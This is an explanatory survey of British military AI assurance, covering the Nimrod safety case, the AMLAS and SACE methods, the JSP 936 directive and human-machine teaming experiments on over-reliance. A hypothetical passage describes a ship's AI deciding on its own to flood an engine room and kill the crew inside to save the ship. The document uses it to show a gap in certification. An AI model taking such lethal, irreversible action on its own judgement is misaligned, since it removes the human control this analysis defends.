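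The best-known example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it missed the key dangers.

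The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts how the work became a paperwork exercise, and how earlier incidents that should have been warnings did not change the conclusion.

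A long record of safe flying is evidence, but the rule of three limits how much it can show about rare accidents. The aircraft had also changed. According to Risktec, the review found that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss. Flights before 1979 were no evidence about the two later flaws. A developer could make the same mistake with a learned component by counting years of operation before its latest retraining.

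One remedy is independent challenge, which AMLAS includes by separating testers from developers. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed, so appointing one is not enough. Reviewers also need access to the raw evidence, enough time to study it and the authority to withhold approval.

The safety case could also include counter-evidence. Under AMLAS, the team has to record expected errors and explain any gaps in its data. But the same team writes the explanations, and a weak explanation can look much like a strong one in a diagram. A reviewer would learn more if the case also showed failed tests and rejected models.

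York's templates also mark places where the team must add a confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe a particular part of the main argument. In SACE, for example, the team must list the dangerous situations it has found, show that it has dealt with each, and argue that the list is sufficiently complete. A similar requirement might have made the Nimrod team explain why it thought 30 years of flying ruled out a fire. But people convinced that a system is safe can write a complacent confidence argument too, and the extra pages may make the case harder to review.

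In a later speech, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that ministers had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, many of which clarified responsibilities and simplified procedures. He also recalled that the safety case had produced "a large amount of paper" saying the aircraft was safe. British industries still use safety cases, which the nuclear industry adopted in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor. Habli and colleagues concede that there is no robust evidence of how well safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. Researchers could test York's remedies by planting known flaws in several safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find with and without confidence arguments.

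### Who uses the methods

Most public evidence of uptake comes from research. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that a team can apply AMLAS to a pedestrian detector much like the one in the guidance. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes a railway method that draws heavily on SACE, though it is for systems still at the concept stage. Neither work shows that the methods prevent accidents. In the 2026 version of SACE, four years after the first issue, the case studies meant to provide fuller examples are still planned.

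Safety cases have spread more widely than York's method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of York, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. That work builds mainly on papers about the most capable general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that the companies use York's methods.

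Helen Niblock of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that AMLAS was useful but that the influence of guidance depends on how widely people adopt it. Niblock did not know who would have done the work if York had not. The centre published these remarks in an account of its own impact, so they are not an independent assessment.

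There appears to be no public AMLAS safety case for a military system in service. The most direct sign of military use is a Dstl scientist's statement that AMLAS had "some influence" on the laboratory's guidance. Dstl scientists had themselves reviewed AMLAS and helped to develop some of its ideas.

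## From Dstl guidance to a UK defence directive on dependable AI

Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on artificial intelligence. The ministry had issued it to staff by May 2024 and published the first part that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). "Dependable" means users can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a particular setting. The directive covers much of the same ground as Dstl's 2021 assurance guide, but staff have to follow the directive. By late 2025 the ministry had put senior officers in charge of applying it, but had released very little about how individual systems performed.

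### Dstl's advice of 2021

Dstl divides the problem into layers: requirements, data, computing hardware, the algorithm, its connections to the rest of the machine, the complete machine, and the other systems it meets. An attacker can target any layer, and a fault in one can undo good work in another. For example, an accurate algorithm on a slow computer might produce the command to turn too late for the vehicle to avoid a tree.

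Developers need to know where their data came from, whether the labels are correct and whether anyone could have tampered with them. One check is to have several people label the same images and look for disagreements, although this costs more. Developers should also consider whether an attacker could recover the training data from a deployed algorithm, which might expose secret military images.

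Developers who cannot describe everything an algorithm may do can concentrate on what it must never do. Several algorithms doing the same job can check one another, but this works less well if they learned from the same data and share its weaknesses.

The platform must handle livestock on the road or missing lane markings, and people must be able to maintain it safely. Its safety should not depend on an operator reacting instantly in a confusing situation. Bystanders also need protection, because they are less likely to benefit from the machine.

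Dstl had no good answer for machines that work properly alone but fail when they meet. It may be unclear which machine is at fault and which one to change. Programming every machine to give way does not solve this, because inaction can be dangerous and an enemy could exploit a machine that always yields.

### The five principles of 2022

The ministry set out five ethical principles in its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*:

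- **Human-centricity:** staff must assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- **Responsibility:** it must be clear who is responsible for a system and how people control it.
- **Understanding:** the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their roles.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must act early to reduce the risk of unintended bias and harm.
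- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

JSP 936 turns these principles into duties. Under human-centricity, for example, a team must identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. The ministry expects the principles to conflict and leaves each team to balance them. A senior officer must ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks when ethics and military effectiveness conflict. The Australian method has no equivalent step, but the British directive gives the officer no rule for deciding between the two.

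### Whom the directive binds

The directive applies to all ministry staff, including those who research, buy, use or dispose of AI systems. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, plans missions or helps to manage personnel. It applies to suppliers only when ministry teams write its requirements into contracts.

The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Many of the supporting tools were unfinished, so the cover note describes the directive as in many respects "the aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot meet a requirement has to assess the extra risk and plan how it will comply later.

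The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI. It argues that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, and that developers can probably modify most systems to achieve meaningful human control. A list would soon go out of date, but without one the directive rules out no type of weapon in advance. Teams must still reject AI where it would be too hard to assure for the risk involved.

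### Senior officers and approval levels

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have suitable assurance and clear lines of responsibility. When a system moves from development into service, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. Every year, each organisation's executive board must send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check.

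Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body for the whole of Defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, which can delegate the decision |

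This scheme is weak because teams rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. Suppose a team wants to use the vehicle-labelling drone to help choose targets. Mistaking an ambulance for a military lorry could be disastrous, but the team expects an analyst to check every label, so it rates the remaining risk as moderate, which allows its own organisation to approve the project. If the analyst stops checking after a month of good results, the real risk is much higher, and nobody more senior has considered it.

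Rating projects without their safeguards would send far more of them to senior officials, so the ministry has a reason to avoid it. A reasonable compromise would be to count a safeguard only after the team has shown that it works. The directive singles out AI used in physical attacks for "special attention", but referral to the central policy unit seems to depend on the rating.

The criteria for the ratings belong in Part 2 of the directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. Part 2 is "not currently available to the general public", according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of an AI ethics training tool made with Dstl, so outsiders cannot see what separates a major risk from a moderate one. Another page on the same website, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions a five-question primer in Part 2. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, has published some other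 guidance, including a handbook for practitioners that, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, follows the stages of a system's life.

### Duties through a system's life

The directive does not prescribe a development process, but it sets requirements for each stage:

1. **Planning.** The team takes legal advice, assesses the ethical risks and plans how it will meet the five principles.
2. **Requirements.** It looks for hazards that the AI introduces and reports them to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system. It also defines the conditions in which the AI will work.
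3. **Data.** As in York's AMLAS method, it keeps training, test and verification data separate. It also records where all the data came from.
4. **Model development.** It documents the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses for anyone who might use or adapt it.
5. **Verification and validation.** It tests the AI across its intended conditions, including unusual cases, and shows that it behaves safely outside them.
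6. **Use.** The users monitor both the AI's performance and its surroundings, in case conditions move beyond those the team tested.
7. **Modification.** After an update, the team tests old abilities as well as new ones, because retraining can make a model forget what it had learned.

Like AMLAS, the directive takes its criteria for good data from a paper by Ashmore and two York researchers. Some regulators give more specific advice. The military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on models that stay fixed after training and operate only within defined conditions.

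### Heavy reliance on testing

The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a learned model. In its view, the system's performance is what matters, so testing has to provide most of the evidence. But testing provides limited evidence about rare failures, and the directive recommends but does not require that teams justify how much testing is enough.

Teams can also argue that AI poses no more risk than the person or system it replaces. This standard is practical because the alternative is often a person who also makes mistakes. But a person and a program with the same error rate can pose different dangers. A tired analyst may mislabel a few vehicles at random, while the drone's software may mislabel every snow-covered bus, and an enemy who discovered that weakness could exploit it.

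The comparison also requires a good test of both the human and the machine. In February 2025 the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials, heard that such tests were not yet effective across a range of tasks. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) call for defence-specific tests of people and machines working together. The directive therefore allows teams to make an argument that they may not yet have the tools to support.

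### Language models and agents

JSP 936 has no separate procedure for general-purpose models, so a language model used in personnel management must meet the same requirements as other AI. Common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot are exempt if little depends on the result, although users remain responsible for checking it. The directive warns that plausible but wrong answers can lead people to make bad decisions.

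A team can define the intended conditions more easily for one use of such a model than for the model itself. For example, it could approve a model for summarising supply reports, provided the reader can open the originals. Using the same model to summarise intelligence about a possible target would require a new assessment.

Staff must label documents and images they produce with AI if the AI is within the directive's scope. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request showed that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify the AI's output. This may be consistent with the exemption for office tools. But without a record, the ministry would struggle to find every affected document if a widely used model turned out to have a serious fault.

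AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, are harder to control. Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems told the panel in February 2025 that unlimited freedom for agents would create unlimited risk, and recommended independent safeguards and formal limits on what they can do. He thought engineers could adapt existing techniques to police swarms of physical machines, but that this might be harder in cyber operations. By December 2025, panel members wanted the ministry to include agents in its list of main challenges when it updated its policy.

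### Early results

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the main public account of how the directive is working. It summarises statements from the senior officers. Seventeen organisations had appointed a senior officer, including the Army, Dstl and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics, while a minority said they were not yet using AI.

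The ministry described its progress as at "a formative stage". The biggest difficulty in every statement was finding enough qualified people. Some officers relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs, and larger organisations needed dedicated teams. The officers do not test or certify systems themselves, so a shortage of experts limits what they can know about the risks they oversee.

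The ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. Readers cannot check this because the published evidence does not include the number of systems in each risk category or show whether anyone had rejected or halted a project. This information would reveal little to an enemy and would show whether the approval process ever changes a decision.

The ethics panel provides some outside scrutiny but can only advise, according to the Ministry of Defence. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) criticised the ministry for refusing to publish the panel's minutes, even though independent members had repeatedly asked for openness. The following month the ministry announced that it would publish them, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The panel met only twice in 2025, in February and December, and members asked for more frequent meetings,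 according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) contain more candid views than the senior officers' report. In May 2024 the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports submarines, described how they were putting the directive into practice. Participants warned that ethical risk assessments could become a "tick-box exercise".

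They also discussed urgent purchases in wartime, when there may be little time for testing. One suggestion was to compensate by buying more explainable systems, but the directive accepts that some decisions may be impossible to explain. Others doubted that the ministry should ever trade reliability for speed. The question has become more pressing since April 2026, when the ministry opened a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). The ministry had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million.

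A 2026 review of the directive by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including what counts as adequate evidence and how people interact with AI. It found that the directive is a useful foundation but still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The ministry had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

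### The House of Lords inquiry

A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems in 2023 and took evidence from the ministry and several members of its ethics panel. In its report that December, the committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control.

The government declined to adopt an official definition. JSP 936 notes that there is no agreed definition of autonomous systems, but for its own purposes describes them as systems that can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry has also avoided ruling out AI in its nuclear systems. The Submarine Delivery Agency told the ethics panel that people would always control Britain's nuclear weapons, however those systems used AI. This promise is narrower than the ban the committee wanted, because AI could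 still shape the information people act on.

Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raised concerns about human control. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, called for stronger limits.

### Duty holders and machines that learn

British forces manage dangerous activities through duty holders, who are personally accountable for risks to life. More serious risks need a more senior duty holder. The system dates from the Haddon-Cave report on the Nimrod disaster. Spayne, a weapon engineer in the Royal Navy, argues with Lacey and colleagues in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that the system does not suit machines that learn.

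The system relies on two separate judgements. Engineers show that equipment is safe to operate, and training authorities show that people can operate it safely, much as a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. A learning machine is equipment that also does part of the operator's job. Engineers used to certifying equipment cannot easily predict the machine's decisions, and people who train sailors do not know how to check a model's training data.

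One of their examples is a fire in a ship's engine room. The ship's AI calculates that the engineers inside can neither put out the fire nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the room and floods it with gas, which kills the engineers but saves the ship. Certifying the valves and the gas system does not show whether this was the right decision, and there is no human officer whose training anyone could examine.

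Spayne and colleagues therefore propose that specialists in data and AI make a third judgement, that a machine is "safe to operate itself safely". They expect that some machines will never pass. They also recommend that crews be able to adjust a machine's autonomy as they would a volume control. The proposal was still hypothetical, and they were using interviews to check it. In 20 earlier interviews with people from the ministry and industry, most interviewees had confused automated systems with autonomous ones.

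The ministry prefers to adapt its existing structures, partly to avoid duplicating work. The Submarine Delivery Agency told the ethics panel that its safety processes could handle the additional questions AI raises. JSP 936 fills part of the gap by requiring evidence about training data and staff with the right skills. But the senior AI officers do not certify systems, and the duty holders still need someone who can judge the evidence. A third certificate would clarify that responsibility but would not fix the shortage of experts.

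### AI from outside suppliers

Companies will supply much of the AI that the ministry uses. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, warned that government buyers face opaque supply chains, too little ethical checking and weak security testing. These risks are greater in national security, where there is less tolerance for error.

Under JSP 936, bought-in AI needs the same level of confidence as AI the ministry develops itself. Suppliers must show that they are competent and justify their use of other companies' software. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented. A small firm that builds a vehicle detector for the ministry could probably do this, but the developer of a commercial language model may be unwilling or unable to account for all of the vast amount of text used to train it. The ministry's teams may have to make up for missing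 evidence with their own tests, which again require scarce experts.

The senior officers reported that suppliers varied in quality and contract terms were inconsistent. In response, the ministry encouraged standard questionnaires and "model cards", which summarise a model's uses and limits, and planned forums for sharing experience of suppliers. In April 2026 a defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that the ministry applied "rigorous commercial procurement, assurance, and governance processes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026).

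Suppliers may also limit what customers can do with their models. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how those limits can conflict with fast purchasing and military need. A unit that discovers a limit during an operation could lose a tool it relies on, so the buyer needs to settle permitted uses and continued access before signing.

### Dstl after the Strategic Defence Review

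The government reorganised defence while the directive was taking effect. In April 2025 Dstl joined a new group under the National Armaments Director, alongside the organisations that buy equipment and submarines, according to techUK's *2025 the year in defence*. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review then proposed a Defence Research and Evaluation organisation for early-stage work, "an evolution of the current Dstl", according to techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review*.

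UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025) reports that a separate body, UK Defence Innovation, started in July 2025 with £400 million a year to bring new technology into the forces. Asked when the new research organisation would be fully operational, the minister Maria Eagle replied that the ministry was making substantial changes to the whole process from science to equipment support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). A year later Dstl was still working under its own name, and there is no public sign that the new research organisation has replaced it.

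Being in the same group as the buyers could help Dstl's scientists influence contracts early, when it is cheapest to ask a supplier for data and test results. It could also pressure them to approve equipment that the group wants to deliver quickly. The directive recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for large or risky projects.

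## Human-machine teaming in UK defence research

Human-machine teaming, the design of systems in which people and machines work as a single unit, has shaped much British research on military autonomy since May 2018, when the Ministry of Defence published a concept note on it. Dstl has since set out what human control of AI depends on, and its scientists have helped test how people respond to right and wrong advice from a machine. The experiments are small, but they suggest that people who check a machine's output may miss many of its errors.

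### The 2018 concept note

*Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2018, considers how AI and robots could change war up to 2035. The ministry argued that advantage will go to the side that combines people and machines most effectively, which may not be the side with the newest or most expensive algorithm.

One reason for teaming people with machines was that they have different weaknesses. Machines do well at tasks with clear rules, such as sorting documents, but badly at judging ambiguous scenes, such as whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. People understand context better, but their attention drifts and they cannot keep up with the volume of data from modern sensors. Complex automated systems also tend to fail suddenly in situations they weren't designed for, so a person has to be able to take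 over. The ministry also expected any technical lead to be short-lived, because companies own the best AI and rivals will try to steal it.

Its main example was a 2005 chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at directing the machines. The result is weak evidence about war, since chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board.

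The UK Ministry of Defence limited its conclusions to narrow AI, which handles specific tasks, and said they would not hold for machines as versatile as the human brain. General-purpose models have since become good at some of the tasks the ministry listed as machine weaknesses in 2018, including interpreting images and sound. Designers therefore need to test whether people or machines do a task better instead of relying on that list.

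The ministry asked for experiments and training with real users, against opponents who think for themselves. It wanted systems that monitor an operator's mental workload, controls that many different operators can use, and ways to certify machines that adapt. It also rejected the practice of automating whatever is easy and leaving the rest to people, because it thought this would produce cheap systems that cope badly with surprises.

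The term "human-machine teaming" spread through the Ministry of Defence, though projects that used it did not necessarily follow the method. The British Army (2022) titled its approach to robotics "Generating Human-Machine Teams", and the ministry's equipment buyers used the phrase as a purchasing category in *Human Machine Teaming* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2022). In *Decision-making*, part of a ministry project on future command, Walker and Smeddle (2024) examined how such teams reach decisions. Dstl's Intelligent Ship project studied crews that work with several AI agents, including what to do when the agents' recommendations conflict.

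### Teaming, remote control and supervision

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Dstl describe teaming as an approach in which designers allocate functions between people and AI to meet goals such as performance, safety and legality.

Under remote control, a person steers a drone continuously. Under supervision, the drone flies its own route while a person watches and can step in. With decision support, software offers advice, such as labels for the vehicles on a road, and a person decides what to do. A human-machine team can use all three and switch between them as conditions change, which the Ministry of Defence calls variable autonomy. Its designers also have to treat the people as part of the system and consider what the operators know about the software's weaknesses and how much work they can handle.

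Switching matters because human attention is limited. In 2016 trials by Dstl and the defence company QinetiQ, operators could manage four or five systems at once as long as no single system needed concentrated attention. An operator can watch video feeds from four circling drones, but will neglect the others while flying one through difficult terrain. The ministry also cited trials in which people controlled swarms of 80 or more aircraft that appeared to the operator as a single object.

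### Designing a team around a recognition aid

The design work can be illustrated with the vehicle-labelling drone. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass in an hour, and 20 of them are military lorries. The software flags 18 of the 20, but also flags 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles. The designers might proceed as follows:

1. List the functions. Someone or something has to find each vehicle, label it, check the flags, write the report and notice when conditions change.
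2. Allocate them. The software finds and labels vehicles because it can watch all of them without tiring. The analyst checks the flags and writes the report, which requires knowledge of the context, such as whether a convoy is carrying aid.
3. Decide what each side must know about the other. The analyst needs to know that most flags are false and that snow makes the labels unreliable. The software needs a way to detect that the analyst has fallen behind.
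4. Set the handovers. If the images start to look unlike the training data, the software warns the analyst in time to start counting by eye.
5. Train the analyst, then measure how the two perform together, including how often the analyst accepts a wrong label.

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. Each flag takes 30 seconds to check, so the analyst spends about 34 minutes of each hour checking them. If traffic doubles, the checks take 67 minutes an hour, and the analyst can no longer do the job.

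The allocation also leaves nobody to look for the two lorries the software missed. Checking a random tenth of the 933 unflagged vehicles would take the analyst another 47 minutes and still leave a nine in ten chance of missing either lorry. The designers have to add a second analyst, improve the software or accept a known rate of missed lorries.

Training can familiarise people with these errors. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on a mine-recognition aid, the experimenters first showed participants sonar images of a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. The analyst could see similar examples from the road before relying on the labels.

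### What human control depends on

Boardman and McNeish, building on NATO studies in which Dstl took part, list six things that determine how much control a person has:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change what the system does, either at the time or by setting limits in advance;
- enough time to decide and act;
- enough understanding of the situation;
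- enough understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its output;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave.

Each is a matter of degree. When traffic doubles, the drone's analyst still has the authority to reject a label but no longer has time to do so. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal" control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame and has little influence over what happens.

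An operator cannot fix most of these conditions during a mission, so many other people have to act beforehand. Boardman and McNeish divide this work into stages, summarised here with the people most likely to carry out each one.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do for human control |
|---|---|---|
| Law, policy and doctrine | Politicians, policy makers and military leaders | Set the rules and say who is accountable |
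| Design and development | Engineers and human factors specialists | Allocate functions and design the displays and controls |
| Testing and evaluation | Testers and legal reviewers | Check that people can exercise control in every intended use |
| Training and mission planning | Trainers, planners and commanders | Teach the system's limits and set constraints for the mission |
| Mission | Commanders and operators | Decide when and where to use the system, monitor it and intervene |
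| Debrief | Users, developers and commanders | Report failures, misuse and loss of control, and correct the causes |

Boardman and McNeish also give draft requirements for project specifications. One says that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, make a decision and act on it. The brackets mark a value that each project must work out and test. For the drone, the designers might require at least 30 seconds for every flag in the busiest expected traffic. A tester could check that requirement, but not a general promise of meaningful human control. Choosing the values is the hard part, and they acknowledge that developing specific methods will require significant further work.

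### Over-reliance on wrong advice

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes two forms of over-reliance on automation, in which people either follow wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gives no alert. The drone's analyst would make the first error by accepting a wrong label, and the second by overlooking a lorry the system had not flagged.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), including a co-author from Dstl, tested the first kind in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*. They analysed data from 17 people who searched for targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality. Each person judged 300 objects, half in dim light. A marker appeared over each object, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants, who knew the AI was imperfect, had 2.5 seconds to make their own decision.

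In dim light, the average participant was right 84.5 per cent of the time overall, but only 43.5 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these trials, because even very confident participants were right only about 58 per cent of the time.

Baker and colleagues then combined the recorded answers into simulated groups. A majority vote of eight people was right 99.0 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 42.6 per cent when the AI was wrong. Voting did not help when the AI was wrong because the same wrong marker misled most of the group. Eight army analysts checking the same software could have the same problem.

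The groups were right 89.4 per cent of the time overall, which implies that the AI was right in about 83 per cent of trials. Someone who copied the AI every time would therefore have scored almost as well as the average participant. Following the AI was a reasonable strategy for anyone who could see little in the dim light, so the low scores on wrong-advice trials do not prove that participants were careless. But they do show that individual participants added little as a check on the AI. The reported results include no unaided condition, so it is unclear how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy.

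The researchers also recorded brain activity. A program that combined signals from eight people was right 68.3 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, so some participants' brains may have registered the correct answer even as they gave the wrong one. The program was tested on recorded data and was not a working safeguard. The 11.7 million simulated decisions behind the group results all come from the same 17 people, so they provide little extra evidence about anyone else.

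*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared fast advice with slower, more accurate advice, apparently using the same participants. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the groups are again simulated.

| Advice | Average person, AI right | Average person, AI wrong | Group of eight, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, less accurate | 87.1 | 50.2 | 74.1 |
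| Slow, more accurate | 90.3 | 61.1 | 100.0 |

Baker and colleagues think the delay let people form their own view first. This is plausible, but the slow AI was also more accurate, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of timing and accuracy. A better test would change only the delay. If their explanation is right, the drone's software could require the analyst to enter a judgement before it shows its label, though each vehicle would take longer.

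Civilian research also suggests that adding a person does not always improve a system. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. A highly accurate algorithm improved people's performance, but people using it still did worse than the algorithm alone because they overruled correct answers and accepted wrong ones. Matching faces is a narrow task in which context hardly matters, so the result may not carry over to deciding whether a convoy is hostile. Even so, trials of human-machine teams should also measure how the person and the machine each perform alone.

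### Calibrating trust

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in a system to how trustworthy it is. The Ministry of Defence's 2018 note lists four things that affect trust: understanding how a system works, being able to predict what it will do, familiarity and context. Familiarity is the least reliable of these, because an analyst who is used to a drone's labels may stop checking them.

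People's existing attitudes towards AI can also matter. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Participants received guidance that supposedly came from either human experts or an algorithm. According to Lab News' *AI positive people may be more at risk of manipulation claims report*, the guidance was right only half the time, so it was no better than guessing. Among people who received the AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to be careful about staffing a trial with AI enthusiasts.

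Dstl has also studied whether medics are more willing to delegate decisions about which casualties to treat first when the decision-maker shares their values, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*. Researchers measured the values that guided each participant's choices, then set up an AI "lead medic" that either shared those values or did not. Participants reviewed its decisions without knowing that it was an AI. An AI could share a medic's values and still misjudge injuries, so shared values might lead medics to trust it more than they should.

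### Workload, crew size and skill

In *Better Together*, Stanton and Roberts studied a team of serving submariners in a simulated control room. The work was part of a programme that Dstl commissioned because crews are due to shrink while the amount of data grows. Royal Navy submarines keep the sonar operators in a separate room. Bringing everyone together made communication more efficient, but a smaller crew struggled more in the demanding scenarios. Because the study involved only one team, it is unclear how much of this was peculiar to those people. The results suggest that designers should base crew size on the busiest hours, since a crew that can handle the average workload may still struggle at those times.

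An operator's workload can also depend on recent changes in a swarm's size. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) was a civilian study in which 34 volunteers recruited online watched seven-second clips of drone swarms and were asked to name the colour of a drone that vanished. When the swarm shrank by two drones, participants tended to rate their workload higher than when it had been that size all along. When it grew by eight, their accuracy fell. The effects were modest, but in war a swarm would change size whenever the enemy shot down some of its drones.

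Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The ministry's 2018 note warned that people lose skills they do not practise and cited the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as a textbook case. None of these British experiments could measure this because each person took part too briefly. To find out whether the drone's analyst is losing the ability to count by eye, a unit could switch the labels off for an hour each month and compare the results over a year.

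### Objections to teaming

The word "team" is open to objection. Among people, it usually implies a common goal and a sense of "us", according to *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*. Software shares neither in the ordinary sense. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* notes that pilots treat even an advanced autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls, much as a passenger treats the floor buttons in a lift. Calling a machine a team-mate could encourage misplaced trust and suggest that it can take some of the blame.

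Defenders can reply that the design method works just as well without the metaphor. The ministry's note also states that no machine has legal or ethical autonomy and that assessing risk remains a human responsibility. That statement addresses the legal worry better than the psychological one. Official documents could keep the method and call the machine a tool when they discuss responsibility.

Speed is a harder problem because a system that defends a ship against missiles may have to fire before anyone can check its decision. Boardman and McNeish accept that supervision can also fail when an enemy jams the link or when one person has too many machines to watch. They propose exercising control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the system may act. People still make a decision, but they must anticipate situations they cannot see. The forces then need stronger evidence of how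 the machine behaves within those limits, so teaming cannot replace technical assurance.

Even when decisions are made more slowly, humans can lack real control over them. The ministry warned in 2018 that AI could filter information until only one choice looks rational. A commander would then approve it believing the decision was their own. The experiments on wrong advice make this danger more credible.

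Critics can also argue that teaming postpones the question of how much autonomy to allow. In its 2018 note, the ministry expected AI to develop through three overlapping phases, "augment", "parallel" and "supersede", so it did not assume that people would keep their present roles. It had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons, but it suggested that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of war better than people do. A state might then struggle to justify not using them, it suggested.

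Defining autonomous systems narrowly can also postpone the question. The ministry had defined them as systems that understand "higher level intent and direction", which few if any machines could do. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, welcomed signs of flexibility in the note, but the note's glossary still contained the old definition.

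Asking who should perform each function is arguably more useful than asking how autonomous a machine should be. Engineers can test how well a person, a machine and the two together label vehicles, but such tests cannot settle whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill. A government that wants people to make that decision regardless of test results has to state that limit separately.

### Mixed forces after the 2025 review

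The 2025 Strategic Defence Review made these problems more pressing. It proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the Army: 20 per cent crewed platforms, 40 per cent reusable uncrewed ones, and 40 per cent expendable items such as shells, missiles and one-way drones. The crewed platforms would control the uncrewed ones. The review also called for the Navy and the Royal Air Force to combine crewed and uncrewed equipment.

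The percentages do not determine how many machines one person would control, so each unit needs its own tested limit. The 2016 trials suggest that someone who is only watching may be able to manage four or five. A soldier in a moving vehicle under fire may manage none, so the machines must be able to continue safely without attention, or someone else must take them over.

If the enemy destroys a crewed vehicle that is directing several drones, another crew has to find out what the drones are doing and take control of them while fighting its own battle. The 2018 note addressed part of this problem by recommending a pool of machines that many operators can use. Such a pool requires common controls and crews who have practised with machines they do not normally operate.

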